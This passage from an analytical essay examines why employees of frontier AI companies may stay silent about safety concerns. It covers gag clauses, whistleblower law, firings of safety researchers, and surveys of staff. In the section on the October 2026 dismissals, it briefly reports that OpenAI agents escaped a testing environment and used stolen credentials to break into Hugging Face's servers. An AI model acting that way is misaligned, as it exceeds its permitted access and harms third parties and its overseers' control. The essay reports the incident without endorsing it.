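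Several people from Anthropic replied that they were under no such agreement. This was weak evidence from those who still worked there, because OpenAI's employees could have said the same until they resigned. A former employee who had left in June 2023 gave stronger evidence when he said that Anthropic had neither asked him to sign anything of the kind nor offered him money to do so.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then conceded much of the charge. He said Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements, which give departing employees extra pay, and into some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied the terms to vested equity. The company had decided that the practice conflicted with its mission, he said, and had begun removing the terms at the start of June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and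 that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who signed the "right to warn" letter, remembered that his own agreement with Anthropic explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. Anthropic had since released him from it. The main facts are no longer in dispute, but it is still unknown how many people signed and whether anyone at the top intended the secrecy.

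Severance terms are easier to defend than OpenAI's exit papers, because an employee who turns down severance pay loses nothing she already had, whereas OpenAI's departing employees stood to lose something they had already earned. A company that dismisses someone for good reason may also fear an unfair public campaign, and paying him not to mount one can suit both sides. But the contract need not bind him for life or require him to keep its existence secret. Severance also goes mostly to people the company has asked to leave. They are more likely than most to have a grievance, so outsiders should infer little from their silence.

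### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

In Britain, Google DeepMind put the restriction in the contract people signed when they joined. It became public through Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military contracts and its cloud computing deal with the Israeli government, then publicly criticised the company although her contract barred her from doing so for life. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Liguori had always been prepared to lose her job for her activism, but that being sued by one of the world's most valuable companies was a more daunting prospect.

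Her colleagues then looked at their own contracts and found the same clause. On 3 November the Washington Post, which had examined one contract and interviewed two employees, reported that staff were protesting. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) recounts that dozens had joined an internal discussion, and that some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. They worried that the clause could stop researchers from warning the public about the technology they were building. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reports that one employee told the Post that the public often has no other way of finding out about possible harms.

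A Google executive told UK staff that the company does not apply the lifetime ban to people who have left. A spokesperson said that Google had recently rewritten its contracts for new hires so that the ban ends when they leave. The spokesperson also pointed to internal channels for safety concerns. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility."

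The staff want Google to strike the clause from the contracts they have already signed, and IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that those contracts are unchanged. Their demand is reasonable, because a future executive could withdraw an assurance about enforcement far more easily than the company could restore a deleted clause. Google has not disclosed how many people the lifetime ban covers. Its concessions concern only former employees, so a researcher who still works at DeepMind cannot use them until she resigns.

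No report has linked the DeepMind clause to equity. Google's shares are publicly traded, and an employee who has received hers can sell them without anyone's permission. The risk to someone like Liguori is a lawsuit, which Google would have to bring and might lose.

### What the law protects

Many of these terms are at least partly void. The law generally stops a contract from blocking certain reports to certain people, but it gives much less protection to an employee who wants to tell the public that her employer is reckless. The table shows the main rules as of late 2026.

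| Rule | What it protects | Does it cover speaking to the press? |
|---|---|---|
| US National Labor Relations Act | Employees acting together over pay and working conditions, but not supervisors | Often |
| US securities rule 21F-17 | Reports to the SEC of possible breaches of securities law | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Reports by safety staff of catastrophic danger or breaches of the act | No |
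| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Congress has not passed | Reports of AI dangers or lawbreaking to regulators, Congress or the employer | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Reports of breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Sometimes |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Disclosures in the public interest about crime, breaches of legal duty, or danger to health and safety, among other things | Sometimes |

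American labour law is the most changeable of these. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering ordinary employees a severance agreement with a broad ban on criticism. The board had allowed such agreements three years earlier, and in February 2025 its acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that interpreted the ruling most broadly. The law is also meant to protect people who want better working conditions, so it may not cover an engineer whose complaint is that a model could help someone build a weapon.

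The securities rule protects only reports of possible securities violations to the SEC, but it forbids anyone, including a private company, to impede them. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. The complaint about OpenAI alleged much the same thing.

California's SB 53 bars frontier AI companies from using contracts to stop certain employees from warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger, which roughly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. But the act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical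 safety incidents, so a programmer on a product team who notices that a colleague has falsified a test result may not be protected.

The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would close much of that gap. It would cover employees and contractors whatever their role, protect warnings about serious dangers even if the company had broken no law, and prevent anyone from signing those rights away.

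European law goes further towards protecting public statements. Under the EU directive, a person can usually go public if the authorities have failed to act in time on a breach she reported, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. In Britain, a contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, even after the person leaves. A disclosure to a newspaper has to meet stricter tests than one to a regulator. A DeepMind researcher with evidence that a product endangered people might well meet them. It is much less certain that Liguori's objection to military contracts that Google had openly signed would.

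US law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't let her disclose it to a journalist.

### Why a doubtful clause can still deter

One DeepMind employee told the Washington Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Google may instead have copied the clause from one contract to the next without much thought. Google's motive makes little difference to an employee deciding whether to speak, and research on noncompetes shows workers often obey terms that no court would uphold.

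An employee who wants to know what her contract lets her say has to pay a lawyer, who often won't be able to give a definite answer. The same clause may be void for a report about a danger to health and valid for a remark about the chief executive's honesty, and a candid interview is likely to contain both. A short deadline makes it harder to get advice. California requires employers to give people at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. OpenAI's seven-day deadline gave people no more than that minimum, since a week has only five business days. An employee who is forbidden to mention her agreement also can't ask former colleagues whether they signed the same one or what happened when they broke it.

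A clause of doubtful legality is also much more frightening when the company already holds the money, because the employee is then the one who has to sue. To punish a former employee for an interview, Google would have to sue her, in public, over a clause that it has said it doesn't apply. OpenAI could have left a critic out of the next tender offer, and she would have had to sue to get in, probably without being able to prove why the company had excluded her.

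That hold can last for years. In July, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who was starting a company and still worrying about his locked-up OpenAI equity. "It's this huge proportion of my net worth," he said. He did not suggest that OpenAI was using it to keep him quiet, and he suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs.

Contracts can't explain all the silence, though. A clause deters only people who know about it, and many of the DeepMind staff seem to have discovered or remembered theirs after Liguori resigned, so it probably wasn't what kept them quiet before October 2026. OpenAI's exit papers are likewise a good explanation for the silence of people who had just left, but not of people who hadn't seen them yet. Current employees had a simpler reason to be cautious, since their employer could fire them.

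The clauses did not stop everyone either. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Liguori spoke before Google gave its assurance. She told Ette Media in *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) that people's perception of the boundaries differs from "the real boundaries". Google's later assurance suggests that she was right about her own case, but she did not know that when she took the risk.

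### Company policies on raising concerns

A company can also reduce employees' fear of speaking by telling them what they may say and to whom. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which covers AI safety as well as breaches of law and company rules. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC. Employees have also had a 24-hour anonymous hotline since April 2024.

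This answers a good part of the SEC complaint, at least as written. It helps less if an employee distrusts the company's management, because OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle the reports, though some issues may go to the board's audit committee. Current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. OpenAI justifies this by the technology's importance to national security. That concern is reasonable, but the restriction leaves an employee whose evidence is a confidential test result with only official channels.

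When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, began its Publish Your Policies campaign in 2025, OpenAI was the only frontier AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The campaign asks companies to publish their policies and then release evidence that they work, such as the number of reports received. A worried employee can take a published policy to a lawyer without asking her employer for a copy, and job applicants can compare companies before they sign anything.

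The figures would be more useful to outsiders than the policies, because a company can easily promise not to retaliate, and employees may not believe the promise.

### What a gag clause can prove

The documents from OpenAI are strong evidence that the company threatened departing employees with a heavy penalty for criticizing it, but hardly any evidence of what those employees thought. OpenAI gave contented and disillusioned employees the same standard terms, so we can't tell from a signature which of the two a person was. A company hiding wrongdoing would have reason to want such terms, but so would one whose lawyers routinely ask for every protection they can get.

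In the earlier arithmetic, a gag clause lowers the probability that a worried employee speaks, but it doesn't show how many employees are worried. Suppose an outsider believes that 10% of a company's former employees have a serious concern, then learns that they all signed agreements that would keep 95% of worried people quiet. The outsider's estimate of the chance that a silent former employee has a serious concern should fall only from 10% to about 9.5%. Silence is therefore little reassurance, but it is no reason to raise the estimate above 10%. Kokotajlo gave up what he believed was most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he had not yet decided what he wanted to say.

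## What happened to insiders who spoke

An employee unsure whether she can safely criticise her company will probably look at what happened to colleagues who did. Several people who raised safety concerns at AI companies later lost their jobs, and the companies usually gave another reason. Other insiders have criticised their employer by name and still work there.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

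In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

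OpenAI said that three safety researchers it had fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

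The three gave their side a week later, in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but had never put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models easy to monitor. He said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

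Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which OpenAI had let her read for recruiting. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to. They say that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. They also deny leaking a story about a new model to The Information, a technology news site.

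Wang doesn't deny opening the email, and Korbak and Balesni don't deny talking to outsiders at length. The dispute is over whether the rules allowed what they did and whether OpenAI would have fired a less outspoken employee for the same thing. The letter concedes that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", so an employee could easily have broken a new rule in good faith or been judged by a rule that a manager decided on afterwards.

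OpenAI told NPR that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the same memo, the research leader strongly agreed with the three's recommendations to keep working with outside auditors, keep models monitorable and let safety staff talk openly.

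The timing looks bad for the company but doesn't settle much. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's president had signed an accord two days earlier that committed companies to working with an independent evaluator. A company that wanted to punish staff quietly for talking to evaluators would have been unlikely to do it that week.

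### Earlier dismissals

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. In June Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a podcast interview, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises. It runs as follows:

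1. He wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign power from stealing its models, and showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership.
2. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to two or more board members. Leadership was unhappy, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning.
3. Some months later OpenAI objected to a different document, on safety planning, that he had shared with outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal at the time.
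4. A company lawyer asked him about his views on AI and whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI.
5. OpenAI fired him, and told him that the security memo was why it had not merely issued another warning.

He said the sensitive part of the shared document was a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027–2028. He thought this was already public, since OpenAI had published a similar timetable. The company also objected to his telling outsiders that such AI would probably become a government project, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*.

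OpenAI denied that it dismissed Aschenbrenner over the concerns he took to the board, according to NDTV. Both sides may believe their own accounts, even though the two seem to conflict. If he had received a formal warning over the memo, a second offence could lead to dismissal under ordinary disciplinary rules. The company might then say it fired him for repeated breaches, while he would reply that the first "breach" was telling the board about a security problem. His version would worry me much more if the warning was for the memo's content than if it was for something like sending confidential details over an insecure channel, but OpenAI has not published the warning.

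In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* relays the Wall Street Journal's report that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. OpenAI told her she was dismissed for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. An advisory council on well-being had also reportedly asked OpenAI to reconsider adult mode. That makes it a little less likely that OpenAI dismissed her for her opposition alone, though an executive can obstruct a launch in ways that an advisory council can't.

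The best-known case dates from December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on the ethics of AI, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it, and Google then pushed her out. She had set conditions for staying, and Google says it declined them and accepted her resignation rather than dismissing her. Her departure led to an open letter with 7,000 signatures and an inquiry from members of Congress.

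The disagreement here is largely about whether an ultimatum counts as a resignation. The answer may not matter much to a colleague deciding whether to publish an unwelcome paper, because either way the researcher who insisted on publishing one no longer worked at the company.

### Retaliation or an ordinary dismissal?

Some employees who criticize their company also break its rules, and some would lose their jobs even under fair management. Suppose 200 employees at a company have raised a safety concern, and 1% of all staff lose their jobs each year for real misconduct. At that rate, an average of two of the 200 would lose their jobs each year for misconduct, not in retaliation. Both could truthfully tell a reporter that they raised a concern and later lost their job.

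The order of events therefore proves little, especially for people whose job is to raise concerns. If OpenAI had fired Balesni on almost any other date, he would still have said something about safety shortly before.

The company's stated reason proves little too. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic will look for a breach of the rules, and safety researchers have many chances to commit one because they handle confidential material and discuss it with outside experts. Even a real breach is a pretext if the company would have overlooked it in somebody who caused less trouble.

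The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same thing. Wang would have a strong case if ten recruiters had opened an executive's email by accident and kept their jobs, and a weak one if OpenAI had dismissed them all. Only the company has those records, and a court can sometimes obtain them, but a newspaper reader can't. Companies also have decent reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting the privacy of the people involved and avoiding a defamation lawsuit.

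In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that almost nobody could prove Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company. They campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, but their point about her colleagues doesn't depend on whether they are right about her dismissal.

An OpenAI engineer who has to send records to METR would need to know why the company fired Korbak to decide how careful to be. If it fired him for being outspoken, she would be safer keeping her opinions to herself. If it fired him for an honest mistake about what he could share, she would be safer sending METR as little as possible. She could carry on as before only if she knew that he had done something she would never do. Korbak and colleagues wrote that, without a clear explanation, everyone at OpenAI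 "is left guessing where the line is". They are not neutral, but the written rules they requested on working with outside organisations would help regardless of which side is right about the dismissals.

When a company dismisses a critic, it can let someone independent examine the evidence, so that staff don't have to choose between their former colleague's word and that of the executives who removed her. Promising never to dismiss a critic wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone planning to sell secrets to a competitor could protect himself by filing a safety complaint first.

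### The "Right to Warn" letter

The 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 wanted companies to change the rules before the next dispute. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to commit themselves to four things:

- No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risk, and no company may punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other financial benefits.
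- Employees get an anonymous channel for reporting concerns.
- Current and former employees may raise concerns about risk in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
- Companies don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide for herself whether the other channels had failed. It also would have helped most when the only proof was a confidential test result.

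Six of the letter's 13 signers withheld their names, including the four who still worked at OpenAI. The other two had already left and had no job there to lose, so they must have had another reason, perhaps to protect their equity or their prospects elsewhere in the industry. The letter came out less than a month after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements became public.

OpenAI responded mildly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes a spokeswoman who agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". Neel Nanda, who had signed the letter by name, was still at DeepMind when AIWI wrote about it in 2026. He is only one person, though, and most of the criticism that month was aimed at another company.

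### Twenty-two cases

AIWI searched for whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies, found more than 70, and narrowed them to those about AI safety or frontier AI companies. By March 2026 it had published 22, naming the insider in six. AIWI used public information and invited the whistleblowers to review their cases, but it did not ask the companies for their side, so the collection is best read as the insiders' version of events.

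The six named cases, which include that of Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" signatories and that of Gebru, ended very differently. Frances Haugen gave regulators and the press internal documents about harm caused by Facebook's products. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google to explain a censored search engine it was building for China, then resigned. Google later dropped the project. Three of the six people have founded organisations that work on holding AI companies to account.

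Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, including some with its driver-assistance software, and then faced surveillance and sanctions at work. He brought two legal cases and won both, but he received roughly £10,000 in compensation and is still out of work. Even an insider who can prove his case may end up poorer for having spoken.

Shane Jones had the best outcome for an employee. He told Microsoft that its image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures, then took the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features. Jones still worked there when AIWI compiled its list.

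AIWI says all six named cases had some effect on the company, although it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect. The way it found the cases made this almost inevitable, because an insider's complaint that nobody noticed could not have made the list.

The anonymous cases come from press reports between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracked 30 cases and kept the 16 it judged relevant to AI safety. In one, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. In another, more than 30 current and former workers at xAI described users' requests for sexual images of children, some of which its chatbot had fulfilled. An anonymous employee at Meta revealed a policy that let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children, and Meta confirmed that the policy document was real and revised it.

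AIWI stresses that it found more anonymous disclosures in one year than named cases in nearly a decade. The comparison is shaky because the two groups were selected differently, and some of the 16 anonymous disclosures hardly count as insiders warning about safety. At least two rely on government sources rather than people at an AI company, and another is about delays in building data centres.

Still, the xAI case shows that a count of public critics can miss serious concerns. More than 30 people described theirs to a reporter. Fear would explain their anonymity well, but anyone who passes on confidential material has an obvious reason to stay anonymous, whether the material concerns child safety or a product launch.

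### Tracing leaks

Talking to a reporter anonymously is only safe if the company can't identify the source. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff were using a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff paste in a news article, and the system searches internal documents, Slack messages and emails for the same information. It then lists the files or channels containing it and the people who had access to them. The report relied on one anonymous person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

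Such a search could narrow the list of suspects to a few people even if no single document identified the source. For example, an article might draw on three documents at a company with 1,000 employees, where a separately chosen random tenth of the staff could open each. Only about one innocent employee would have had access to all three, so the leaker would be one of about two suspects. A leak about something the whole company had discussed would be much harder to trace.

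Companies with valuable secrets, including OpenAI, try to find leakers. But a tool like this is equally good at finding an employee who reveals that the company skipped a safety test. Employees who have heard of it may stop talking to reporters even if it has never identified anybody.

### Criticism in the open

Many people at AI companies dissent openly and under their own names. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public call to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of them worked at OpenAI, so punishing everyone there who favoured a slower pace would have meant punishing hundreds of people.

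Google's employees have been similarly open about military work. In April 2026 more than 600 of them signed a letter about it, including over 20 directors and vice presidents who signed openly. These senior employees had good jobs and a lot of Google stock, so their signatures are good evidence that they did not expect to lose either over this letter. DeepMind staff have also held a union vote.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, some of which had criticised it, demanding any communications with Elon Musk and details of their funding. Joshua Achiam, a senior employee, publicly criticised the company for this. AIWI calls his criticism "rare public dissent", which is encouraging about how he was treated but suggests that employees seldom speak out this way.

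Signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than speaking alone. A company can't easily replace 600 engineers, and managers would have trouble singling out one of them without everyone noticing why. The first few signers take more risk than the last few, so a letter can fail because too few people are willing to sign first, and the public never hears about it.

### The letter that backed Altman

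The largest public statement by OpenAI's employees supported their chief executive. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, about 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within days.

Many of the employees who supported Altman surely meant it. The board had explained very little, and the company seemed close to collapse. But their equity would also have lost much of its value if the company had fallen apart. OpenAI later told California's attorney general that employees had supported Altman because they believed in the company's mission. Former staff disputed this and pointed to the financial incentives, according to a summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

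That December, Business Insider also reported that longtime employees had phoned colleagues late at night and urged them to sign. Once nine-tenths of the staff had signed, the few who hadn't were conspicuous. Aschenbrenner was one of them, and the lawyer who questioned him before his dismissal asked what he had been doing during the board crisis.

Support for Altman could have been much lower than the 90% signing rate. If 60% of employees wanted him back and all of them signed, and three-quarters of the rest signed because of money or pressure, the total would be 90%, but a third of the signatories would not have wanted him back. Nobody knows the real proportions, but a declaration of loyalty made in front of colleagues, like silence, may reflect pressure rather than opinion.

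### The cases nobody hears about

Outsiders know about Korbak, Gebru and Jones because somebody told the press. An engineer who complains to her manager, gets the problem fixed and is promoted the next year rarely makes the news, so the famous cases probably exaggerate how often speaking ends badly. Beri and Baker found that four of their 30 notable whistleblowers had received death threats, and three of those four were employees of private companies. Because the sample included only notable cases, this 13% rate can't be generalized to all employees who report a problem.

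The bias also runs the other way. An employee who is pushed out may sign an agreement not to discuss it, or may keep quiet because she wants another job in the industry. Dismissal makes some people more likely to speak, since they no longer have a job to protect. The three from OpenAI published their letter the week after they lost their jobs.

Nobody can estimate the risk of speaking from these cases without knowing how many people spoke. Five dismissals would be a rate of 10% among 50 critics, but 0.25% among 2,000. The 394 signatories at OpenAI suggest that the risk of joining a large petition is small. They are much weaker evidence about the risk to someone like Balesni, who dealt with board members and rival companies under his own name.

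Being free to criticise one thing also doesn't necessarily mean being free to criticise another. A Google employee can oppose military contracts based on what she has read in the newspaper, but an employee who thinks a model failed a safety test has only what she saw at work, which her NDA may cover. Months after directors and vice presidents had openly signed the letter on military work, DeepMind researchers were protesting against a contract clause that barred them for life from criticising the company.

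## What employees say in surveys and interviews

Researchers have asked ordinary workers about silence for decades, but hardly anyone has managed to survey the staff of frontier AI companies. In surveys of people who work on AI more broadly, the share with a concern has ranged from 3% to 82%, mainly because the surveys asked very different questions.

### Ordinary workplaces

In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 34 of the 40 employees had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a supervisor. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, a summary of the study, lists eight kinds of issue, including a boss's competence, unfair pay, harassment and ethical problems. Several interviewees didn't feel comfortable raising any issue with the people above them. Their reasons for staying silent included the worry about being labelled a troublemaker,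 a sense that speaking up would be futile, and fear of being punished or of harming other people.

The 34 out of 40, or 85%, includes anyone who described even a single episode of keeping quiet. An employee who once decided not to tell his boss that a colleague was incompetent counts the same as one who kept quiet about harassment for years. Most people who have had a job for a while could probably recall such an episode, so the same result at an AI company wouldn't show that its staff were unusually afraid.

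*Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* (Detert, Burris and Harrison, 2010) used a larger survey, of 439 full-time employees, to try to separate fear of speaking up from the belief that it is futile. A quarter said they had kept quiet about routine problems or possible improvements because raising them would be a waste of time. About a fifth had withheld small suggestions because they feared the consequences. Futility was therefore at least as common a reason as fear, though managers tend to assume that silent employees feel unsafe. Gender, education and income made no statistical difference to how much people withheld. Of those surveyed, 42% withheld information while appearing to talk openly with their managers.

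These figures concern everyday matters, and the balance between fear and futility may be different for serious ones. Someone who is nervous about suggesting a better expense form would presumably be far more nervous about accusing executives of hiding a test result. Employees' sense of futility may not necessarily grow in the same way, because someone who thinks managers ignore small suggestions might still expect them to act on evidence of a catastrophe, if only to protect themselves.

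People may also misdescribe their own motives. Telling a researcher that management never listens is less embarrassing than admitting to being scared of management, so surveys may overstate how often people stay silent because they think speaking up is futile. Others may say they were afraid because it sounds better than admitting they didn't make the effort.

### Worries in the technology industry

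An employee may come to see her worry as an ordinary part of the job. Elisabeth Kelan studied how 41 technology experts, human resources professionals, AI companies and advisers talked about AI hiring tools, which can be biased against some applicants. According to King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks*, the participants described AI as a way to reduce human bias and suggested better training data and audits to make it fairer. They also acknowledged its limits, but rarely treated their concerns as a reason to reject it.

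An engineer who has turned her worry into a list of tests to run might sincerely say in a survey that she has no serious concern, while an outsider with the same information might call the concern very serious. Whether her attitude is sensible depends on whether the tests work, which a survey of attitudes can't show. The share of employees who report concern therefore depends partly on how the survey words the question. The same person could give very different answers to "Do you think your company is acting dangerously?" and "Are there risks that your company hasn't solved?"

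How a company has handled other complaints may also affect what its employees expect to happen if they raise a safety problem. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) is based on 796 complete survey responses from people who work on AI and machine learning, 354 of them in industry and the rest in academia. It concluded that reporting and handling misconduct "remains an ongoing issue" in these workplaces. The survey covered discrimination and working conditions, not dangerous models, but an engineer who watched her company mishandle a harassment complaint has reason to doubt that it would handle a safety complaint any better.

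Surveys of well-paid engineers also leave out many insiders, such as the contractors who check and label much of the data that AI companies use. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance. Workers in that position probably have no equity to lose, but losing a month's wages could be worse for them than losing some equity would be for a senior researcher. Both organisations campaign for workers, which may have affected who took part.

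### What AI company staff say in private

In March 2024, two months before OpenAI's exit agreements became public, a report for the US State Department gave outsiders an early look at private opinion inside frontier AI companies. Gladstone AI, the company that wrote it, had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic (Perrigo 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*). The report quoted some of these employees without naming them or their companies.

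One person worried that their company took a lax approach to safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another thought their company couldn't contain a human-level AI, even though the company expected to build one fairly soon. According to the report, many technical staff privately thought their companies' security would not stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing a model.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that many of these people had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. Changing their contracts would not remove that reason for silence.

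The interviews are good evidence that insiders at some frontier companies had serious concerns that they weren't voicing in public, but they provide very little evidence of how common this was. The 200 experts weren't all employees of AI companies, and the published examples come without a count of how many people agreed with them. Harris described the project as "a de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, so it was more likely to reach worried people than contented ones.

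Harris also said that those who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned. If they are worried because they know more, outsiders should give their opinion extra weight. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to choose a job studying its risks, so they would be more concerned than their colleagues even if both groups had seen the same evidence.

AIWI has also interviewed current and former insiders. In 2025 it said many employees didn't know about their company's internal reporting system, didn't understand it or didn't trust it. One said even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, perhaps because asking suggests the person has something to report. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

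AIWI's interviewees suspected that reporting would achieve nothing and would make their working lives harder, so removing only one of those reasons might not persuade them to speak. As with Gladstone, people willing to talk to such an organisation are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

AIWI has designed a survey with Coventry University for employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. The core questions take about five minutes and a longer set takes ten. They cover what concerns employees are aware of, what stops them from speaking, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. AIWI has promised a report, but its survey page had no results in June 2026.

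AIWI has to verify that respondents work at these companies without identifying them. It tells them they needn't name their employer and can skip any question. To detect impostors, it recruits through channels that give some indication of who people are, asks about trivial details only an insider would know, and looks for inconsistent answers. It also promises to collect no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect fakes. The phrase may refer to something harmless, such as how long a person took, but a nervous employee of a company that hunts for leakers might notice the contradiction and close the page.

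AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies. That should make the answers more honest, because employees have less reason to make their own company look better or worse than it is. It also means the results may not show whether a concern is common across companies or confined to one.

### The 82% poll

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on an October 2026 poll by Movchan Agency, a publicity firm. In the poll, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once.

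The article's headline refers to safety, but the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns. An engineer could truthfully answer yes after keeping quiet about a chatbot that sometimes gets dates wrong, or about a product they thought would disappoint customers. The 82% figure therefore doesn't show how many respondents had kept quiet about a danger to anyone.

The poll also asked about silence and fear in a single question, so employees who had kept quiet because they thought nobody would listen had to answer no or accept a motive that wasn't theirs. The poll therefore can't show whether fear is a more common reason for silence than futility. When Movchan asked people why they had stayed silent, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. If the 42% refers to the people who had kept quiet, it amounts to about 34% of everyone polled.

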